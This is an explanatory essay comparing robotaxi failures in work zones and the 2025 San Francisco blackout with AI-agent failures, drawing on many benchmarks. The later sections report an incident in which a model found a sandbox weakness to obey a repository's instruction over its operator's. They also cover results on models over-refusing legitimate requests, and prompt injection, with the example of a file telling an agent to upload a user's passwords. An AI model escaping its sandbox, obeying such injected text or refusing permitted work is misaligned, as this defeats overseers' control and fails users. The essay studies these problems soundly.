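Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay put. As a fallback, stopping is safe for a roadside crew only if the car stays stopped. The car's software, the remote staff and the roadside crew each acted without knowing what the others were doing. *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, a blog post about the trip, treats the trouble with cones and the wrong instruction as rare errors to be expected, but objects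 that the car couldn't fail gracefully.

Under California's 2026 rules, a remote assistant must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and keep it there, with the driving system performing no functions.

### Too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human first. The outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

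Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but the number of cars may be lower because a car can stop more than once. People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

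Emergency staff had trouble reaching the company too. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and at least one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A queue for help can form quickly. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Suppose each request takes a minute, so 70 agents can handle 70 a minute. Most cars get an answer quickly at 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent.

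One remote-assistance agent for 43 cars may be plenty when the cars run into trouble at different times, but in a power cut they need help at the same time. The stopped cars can also block one another, and an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that agents may have to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately isn't suited to that.

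Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. More agents or an earlier suspension would have helped, but the software also contributed. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and hadn't adapted them to a much larger fleet.

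More staff wouldn't help cars that can't reach the control room. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars could lose their connection when the roads most need to be clear.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to request human help. This removes the cause of the queue, but it also removes a human check. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some of the intersections, and a car that proceeds more decisively has to detect the officer on its own.

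California's new reporting rules will reveal only part of this problem. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the state dropped the old disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations", which replace part of those reports. A stop counts as an immobilization only if the car is in an active travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A robotaxi that blocks an intersection for ten minutes, then drives on after its request for help is answered, doesn't count. Most of San Francisco's nearly 1,600 stoppages would therefore probably go unreported.

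### Telling the car before it arrives

Road agencies often know about a closure days ahead. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format for publishing the details, so a mapping company doesn't need separate software for every state. A feed is a text file of map data in which each entry gives a stretch of road, a direction, and a start and end time. An entry can also include which lanes are closed and whether anyone has verified the location and times. A company downloads the feed, matches each entry to its own map, and sends the result to its cars.

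The official registry had 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). The publishers listed by the U.S. Department of Transportation include a Missouri county, the Pennsylvania Turnpike and the National Park Service, so 40 feeds doesn't mean 40 states. A state's feed may also leave out work by its cities and utilities. Some agencies are moving to a successor standard, Connected Work Zones, which Colorado was the first to adopt, in 2025.

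A feed can also be out of date. The U.S. Department of Transportation removes feeds from its *Work Zone Data Feed Registry* if they have been offline for a long time or their data are significantly out of date, so these feeds can stay listed for a while. The department archives each feed at least every 15 minutes, but this doesn't measure how long a crew's change to a work zone takes to reach the feed. Nobody appears to have published a national figure for that delay.

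Delays in reporting changes matter more on short jobs. If a change takes 15 minutes to get from the crew to the car, the car has outdated information for 0.3% of a three-day closure, but for a quarter of a one-hour job. Planned closures are easier to handle because an agency can publish the entry before the crew arrives. When a foreman moves the cones 200 feet at midnight to let a truck in, somebody has to measure and report the new position, and the crew may move the cones back before the update arrives. Connected arrow boards and cones that transmit their location can shorten the delay, but only where crews use them.

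The two possible errors in a feed have very different costs. If rain cancels a job and the entry stays up, cars take a needless detour. If a closure is missing, a car may treat the road as open. Good coverage can even make the missing closures more dangerous. In the earlier example, a lane was closed once in a thousand passes, and a camera report of cones raised the probability of a closure to 33%. Now suppose a feed lists 80% of closures. On a lane with no entry, the prior probability falls to about 1 in 5,000, and the same cones raise it to only

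(1 / 5,000) × 500 ≈ 0.10, or a probability of about 9%

The calculation is right on average, but when a closure isn't listed, it makes the car give less weight to its camera data. That is another reason for the software to slow the car even when the evidence of cones is weak.

Feeds work best for planned closures like the ones Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix. They help less with an officer's traffic break, which may end before anyone can publish it.

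### California's rules for emergencies and trucks

California has created a faster way to keep self-driving cars out of emergency areas. Under rules announced on April 28 in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an emergency official can send a company a message that identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

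The deadline sets when the company must send the instruction, not when the cars must leave. A car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes, and one stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. The instruction also has to reach the cars over a network that may be down.

Most work zones fall outside this rule because the state defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. That may include a burst water main, but not a scheduled lane closure.

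Since July 1, 2026, companies that apply for or renew a driverless testing permit for light vehicles have also had to certify that they answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one caller waited about a hundred times as long. The rules also require that the person who answers know the car's situation, and that the company's remote staff be able to immobilize the car or have it move as the official directs. Companies must describe how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum per car.

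Heavy trucks have an extra problem with detours, since a road that is fine for cars may have a low bridge. California therefore limits driverless trucks to routes that are legal for their size and weight, and generally keeps them off local roads with limits of 25 mph or less unless these are on a direct route to a depot or similar site. When road work or an emergency forces a truck off its route:

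- A human driver, if there is one on board, takes control and follows the directions of first responders, traffic-control workers and signs.
- If nobody is on board, a remote assistant or remote driver must follow those directions.
- If the detour conflicts with the truck's height, length or weight limits, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can safely take the route.
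- Nobody may choose an alternate route using only an ordinary consumer map.
- A truck may take an emergency alternate route for safety, but not to keep a delivery on schedule.

Under these rules, a human interprets the detour, so the truck doesn't have to read a series of temporary signs. But a remote assistant can follow a flagger's directions only if the truck stops or asks for help in time and its cameras show the flagger clearly.

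### Driving in fewer places

A company can also narrow the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it stopped freeway service in 2026. California's rules let the DMV impose limits on location, speed, weather or the number of cars. A smaller fleet would have reduced the queue for remote assistance in San Francisco.

The main drawback is longer trips. A 12-mile trip takes about 11 minutes at 65 mph and 29 minutes on streets at 25 mph. The table compares this with the drawbacks of other safeguards for a fleet that gives 400,000 rides a week, Waymo's figure in February 2026. It assumes every car carries a passenger. The other inputs are invented, apart from the 7,200 needless stops calculated earlier.

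| Safeguard | Times used per week | Delay each time | Passenger hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all freeways | 40,000 | 18 minutes | 12,000 |
| Avoid freeways at night | 6,000 | 18 minutes | 1,800 |
| Stop when unsure (needless stops only) | 7,200 | 2 minutes | 240 |
| Route around listed closures | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 |
| Ask a remote assistant at each closure | 1,000 | 1 minute | 17 |

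Putting a human driver in every car would take up no passenger time, but it would require about 200,000 hours of paid work a week. The Xiaomi crash also shows that a driver may still get too little warning.

Asking for help looks hundreds of times less disruptive than avoiding freeways, and it probably is when the car recognises a closure. But neither asking nor stopping works if the car confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one, and rerouting fails if the closure is missing from the data feed. Avoiding all freeways keeps the car out of closed freeway lanes even when the software and the data are both wrong, so it is a sensible temporary measure after repeated failures.

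The restriction also moves driving onto surface streets, which have their own trenches and flaggers, and more pedestrians and intersections. While driverless cars stay off freeways, the company can't observe how they handle closures there, so it has to test any fix in simulations, on closed tracks or with test drivers who are ready to brake.

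## What carries over to general AI agents

A general AI agent is a language model that does tasks with software tools, such as browsing a website, editing files or issuing refunds. The rules and surroundings of its work can change as suddenly as a road does in a work zone. Researchers have tested agents on changed websites, incomplete policies, faulty repairs and conflicting orders. These tests are better evidence about agents than robotaxi recalls are.

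### When a website or tool changes

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) let web agents learn reusable routines on one version of a website, then gave them the same tasks on another version. The 355 tasks involved a developer platform, an online shop's control panel and a publishing system. The researchers checked by hand that every task was still possible after the change.

One method for learning routines succeeded on 53.7% of the tasks on the original sites and 41.8% on the sites with changed layouts. Pop-up windows cut success to 24.4% on the original sites and 15.8% on the changed ones, so they lowered it more than the new layouts did. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists pop-ups, slow connections and companies' trials of new layouts among the ordinary changes that can break a web agent.

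The learned routines often still suited the task, but the current page no longer allowed the next click. When the researchers added a check of which actions the page allowed, average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3% without any relearning. An agent can also keep notes on how to use a tool. These are its closest equivalent to a car's map, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that they become invalid when the tool's interface changes.

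More varied training helps, as it did for detecting work zones. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs from different eras of the internet and set the same 231 goals on each design. Agents that worked from a page's text became brittle after training on only one design. So Ishmam and Marino had people correct a plan for each training task on one design, then had a stronger agent carry out the plans on several. Training a small Qwen model on the stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%.

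Some failures take less work to repair. An agent calls a tool by sending a structured request with named fields, such as a date or a customer number. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed fields, put outdated examples in the tool descriptions and added similar-looking tools, without changing how the original tools worked. Of 200 test requests, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 45 that it had got right before the changes.

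The researchers then added a checker that compared each call with the tool's current definition. If the call was invalid, the model received a list of errors and tried again. This recovered 33 of the 45 failures and raised overall accuracy from 58% to 80.5%. In a separate run, the model tried again without the list and reached only 61%.

The checker worked so well because all 45 failed calls were invalid or incomplete, which software can detect without knowing the right answer. A path into a closed freeway lane has no such defect, and neither do some wrong tool calls. Of the 84 calls the model got wrong on the changed interfaces, including requests it had also failed before the changes, 11 passed the checker. The researchers also invented the changes themselves, although nine of the 11 real changes they looked up at Notion and Stripe were similar.

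Even regrouping the same actions can affect an agent. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested eleven models on up to 32 arrangements, for example with several tools merged into one. The effects were large and differed from model to model.

### When the written rule leaves out a case

A customer-service agent usually works under a written policy. Suppose an airline's policy says that travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations "given health or weather reasons", but the airline also wants to pay for other unforeseen events. An agent that follows the text will refuse refunds to some customers the airline meant to help.

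*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes 21 airline tasks built around gaps like this one. Gemini 3 Pro completed 66% of the original airline tasks but only 1% of those with gaps. When the researchers added the missing clarifications in plain words, it completed 90%. The model could do the work, so its failures came almost entirely from gaps in the specification.

The researchers looked for gaps among tasks that four leading models consistently failed, so the 1% doesn't measure how often real policies fail. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 30%. The gaps began as mistakes in an existing test, whose answer key contradicted its written policy. The researchers treated the answer key as what the airline wanted, but a real airline might prefer an agent that follows the written policy.

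People bend rules more readily than models do. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 models six situations, each at ten degrees of rule-breaking. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of people bought it, while the models nearly always refused. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 combinations of situation and degree, and Google's were in 48.

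In one of the situations, a person has fainted on the sidewalk beyond a red light, and 83% of people said they would drive through to help. This differs from the flagger's wave because nobody with authority has suspended the red light. A model that refuses may be following the law correctly, so the human majority isn't always the right standard. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Training on as few as 50 human explanations made OpenAI's models decide more like people, even in situations unlike the training examples.

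A rule can also change while an agent is working. *When Context Changes* (2026) found that when models erred after several updates, they mostly returned an old value, such as a gluten-free meal for someone who had since switched to a Mediterranean diet. The models still handled equally long inputs without updates easily, so length alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers could often read the current value from a model's internal activity even when its answer used an old one. A car would make a similar mistake if it detected that the flagger's paddle had turned to STOP but still acted on SLOW.

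### When a fix fails on a nearby case

Waymo's cars entered more closed lanes after the June 2026 remedy, and nobody outside the company knows which closures Waymo had tested. Software researchers, however, can measure how much the choice of test cases matters.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that keep running after an update but return different results. For example, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers slightly more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those stored in a company's ledger. A language model has to repair the program, and the repair goes into use only if it passes a test.

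The researchers built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. They listed every repair that could be made from a menu of code fragments and ran each one. A test on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the notes on what had changed, cut this to 6.5%. These percentages depend on the menu. When they added wrong repairs that looked right on typical inputs, about 17% of those still passed the test with the unusual input.

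In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. The table shows how many wrong programs passed each test, counting only programs that ran without an error.

| Model | Typical inputs only | With the unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs were harder to catch, but it wrote few of them, so its figures are less certain. Even when a model makes few errors, a standard test may miss them.

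Choi and colleagues report that feedback on the insurance case made their agent's stored rule so broad that it let an ineligible customer cancel voluntarily. Feedback on that second case narrowed the rule to cancellations for unforeseen reasons. Gemini 3 Pro completed 31% of the tasks that had gaps when it was told only whether it had passed or failed each one, and 74% when it also received an explanation of what it should have done.

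### Wrong goals and incomplete contracts

Two older theories help to classify these failures. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that learned by trial and error keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the paper's best-known example, a game character learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still ran skilfully to the end.

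According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires at least one of two conditions: the training environments are too narrow, or something else coincides with the intended goal in training but later diverges from it. For a self-driving car, that could be staying in the mapped lane.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment, from capability misgeneralisation, where it becomes incompetent there. The difference affects the remedy, because if a planner's goal is wrong, better predictions can make matters worse by helping it pursue that goal more effectively.

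*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's written objective to a contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which summarises the argument, describes the ideal as a "complete contingent contract", one that covers every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because nobody can foresee every situation and each extra clause takes time to negotiate. DiSorbo and colleagues add that an athlete may avoid asking for an injury clause because the request would hint at a hidden injury.

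Law, custom and other outside structures fill the gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can use such structures too.

| Road failure | Closest theory | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A learned planner drives smoothly down a mapped lane that a crew has closed | Goal misgeneralisation | Following the lane was nearly always right in training |
| A car stops at a double yellow line that a flagger is waving it across | Incomplete contract | The rule has no exception for flaggers |
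| Waymo's cars leave stopped school buses | Incomplete contract, if the written priorities had the gap | Two rules conflicted and the wrong one won |
| Waymo's cars miss ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Neither | The software failed to recognise the signs |
| Requests for help pile up in the San Francisco blackout | Neither | Too many cars needed too few people at once |

The first row fits only loosely if the planner learned by copying human drivers, because Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for systems that learn from rewards. Waymo's ranking of other hazards above cones could belong in either of the first two rows. It may be goal misgeneralisation if the software learned the ranking from data, but if an engineer wrote the ranking, the written objective was at fault.

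Traffic law deals with its own gaps partly by giving flaggers and police officers the power to decide on the spot.

### Orders from people with different authority

An AI office assistant may receive orders from several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with requests from people with different jobs and levels of authority. In one example, a chief executive wants the company to stop developing a new model, while an engineer wants to keep working on it and post updates on a personal blog. The assistant has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.

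Nearly all the models were less accurate when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time with compatible requests and 86.8% with conflicting ones. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4% to 82.0%.

Another test measured both errors that a car can make with people in the road. Each model guarded confidential records, such as salaries, that only certain employees were allowed to see. The privacy score below measures how well the model withheld the records from everyone else, and the utility score measures how well it served people with permission.

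| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 differ much like two cars with different thresholds for obeying people. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both scores, so it was better at telling the two groups apart. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score also fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) found a similar split among agents that represent one party while talking to another. Some refused only the other side's improper requests, while others also refused many of their own side's legitimate requests.

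More levels of authority make it harder for AI agents to follow the right instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, labelled instructions with up to 12 priority levels and told the models which numbers outranked which. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with two levels.

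Part of this gap comes from strict scoring. Each coding task had six instructions that should win, and a model had to follow all of them. If it followed each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all six in only

0.92⁶ ≈ 61%

of tasks. That is about what GPT-5.4 scored on the coding tasks when it reasoned at length. But the number of levels mattered too. With the number of winning instructions held constant, going from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with conflicts lowered the models' scores by 7 to 24 points.

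The order of priority in a work zone has only about four levels and stays the same every day. Zhang and colleagues assigned priorities at random, so a model couldn't rely on common sense about who usually outranks whom. That makes their test harder than following priorities in most offices, but it measures whether a model can apply a ranking it has just received.

### The flagger and the web page

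A driver must obey a flagger who steps into the road, even though nobody mentioned her before the trip. By contrast, developers usually train software agents to treat instructions they find in a web page or file as information rather than commands, because anyone could have written them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in a page to exploit agents that would obey them.

Models vary enormously in how well they resist tool output that conflicts with what the user wants. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on two kinds of conflict. When a user contradicted the operator's standing instructions, the models followed the operator 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool conflicted with what the user wanted, they followed the user 69.6% of the time. On this second test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and a Qwen 3 model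 scored 5.4%. A detailed warning about untrusted text raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%.

The defaults differ for good reasons. An impostor flagger has to stand in traffic with a vest and a paddle and can mislead only the cars that pass, whereas hiding a command on a web page takes almost no effort and the command can reach every agent that reads the page. The law also gives real flaggers authority over drivers, but the author of a web page has none over other people's agents.

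But an agent that ignored every instruction it found would be useless for much ordinary work. Suppose a user asks it to install a program, and the steps are in a file that comes with the program. The agent has to follow those steps, but it has to refuse if the same file also contains an instruction to upload the user's passwords. Both instructions have the same source, so an agent that judges them only by source will get one of them wrong.

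By asking for the installation, the user authorised the steps it requires, and uploading passwords isn't one of them. A flagger's authority is limited in the same way, since she can wave a car across a double yellow line but can't order the passenger to hand over a wallet. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that permission given to a language model can be specific to an action and a time, and that ignoring all lower-priority text isn't a robust way to follow instructions.

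The paper also recounts an incident that OpenAI reported. The company had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. A public code repository contained an instruction to submit results there as a proposed change, and the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it so that it could follow that instruction, which it then did. The repository's instruction may have been proper for ordinary contributors, but it had no authority to override OpenAI's.

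An agent therefore has to make much the same judgements as the car: who wrote the instruction, whether that person has authority, whether the authority covers this action, and whether it still applies. Identifying the source is often easier for software, because the program that runs the agent can label each piece of text with its source and a message can carry a digital signature, while a car has to judge from a vest and a paddle. Judging what the authority covers is much harder for an agent, because a flagger can ask for only a few things, such as stopping or moving forward, while a web page can contain instructions for anything the agent's tools can do.

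Most tests measure only one of the two possible errors. In McCauley and colleagues' test of tool text, a model could score 100% by doing the user's task and ignoring every instruction in the text. The control tasks left out the conflicting instructions, but they didn't test whether models follow legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score is strong evidence that it resists such attacks, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow the installation file. A complete test would put instructions the model should follow and instructions it should ignore in the same file.

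### How much driving failures can say about agents

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still argue that we can learn little about agents from robotaxis. Hand-written software may have sent the cars into closed lanes, in which case those incidents are not evidence about trained systems. Even if a neural network was at fault, it had to interpret a moving scene in a fraction of a second, while a language model can spend minutes on a single decision. Cars and agents may then have in common only what they share with every rule-follower, such as a clerk working from a badly written form.

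The sceptic can also point out that people can explain an exception to a language model in words. One added sentence fixed most of the policy gaps for Gemini 3 Pro, whereas engineers may have to retrain a driving network or rewrite its planner. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a safety filter that reads the current rules each time it checks a text. It did about equally well on its original rules and on a later batch, with an F1 score of 0.97 on each for simple requests. But the researchers had trained it on both batches, so this doesn't test how it handles completely new rules. On another part of the test, it missed about half the violations under either batch.

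Many software actions can also wait or be undone. An agent that pauses while editing a file doesn't block traffic, and a programmer can restore the earlier version. But nobody can unsend an email, and a cancelled flight may have sold out. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents in customer service, counts it as an error when an agent cancels a booking or issues a refund without a clear sign that the customer wants exactly that. Asking for confirmation works well for one agent, but a company with thousands could end up with a backlog of requests like the one in San Francisco, or with staff who approve every request without reading it.

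The third difference, which makes matters harder for agents, is that roads have a public legal code. A flagger's paddle means the same thing to every driver in a state, whereas a software agent may work under different companies' private policies on the same day. No statute determines whether the chief executive's instructions take priority over those of an engineer or a web page. Developers have to set that ranking themselves, and outsiders often can't check it.

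Researchers found each of these failures in AI agents directly, without reference to cars, so the comparison doesn't depend on a shared cause. The causes may differ, and failure rates don't transfer from cars to agents. For example, we can't use a count of 24 closed-lane entries to estimate how often an agent will mishandle a refund.

Being able to tell an agent about an exception in words also helps less than it seems to. Someone has to notice the gap before writing the missing sentence, and Choi and colleagues wrote theirs after seeing which tasks the models failed. Waymo, too, could describe its closed-lane problem only after its cars had driven into closed lanes. The experiments with changed preferences also showed that a model can receive an update and still act on the old value.

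The road record includes several years of deployment, which the agent tests leave out. The three Waymos near Burlingame probably failed together because they shared software, and companies also run many copies of one language model. If a refund policy is ambiguous, a thousand copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand clerks will read it in different ways and some will ask a manager. A wrong refund is also harder to spot than a robotaxi in a closed lane because it looks like any other refund, so a company may not find the mistake until somebody checks the accounts.
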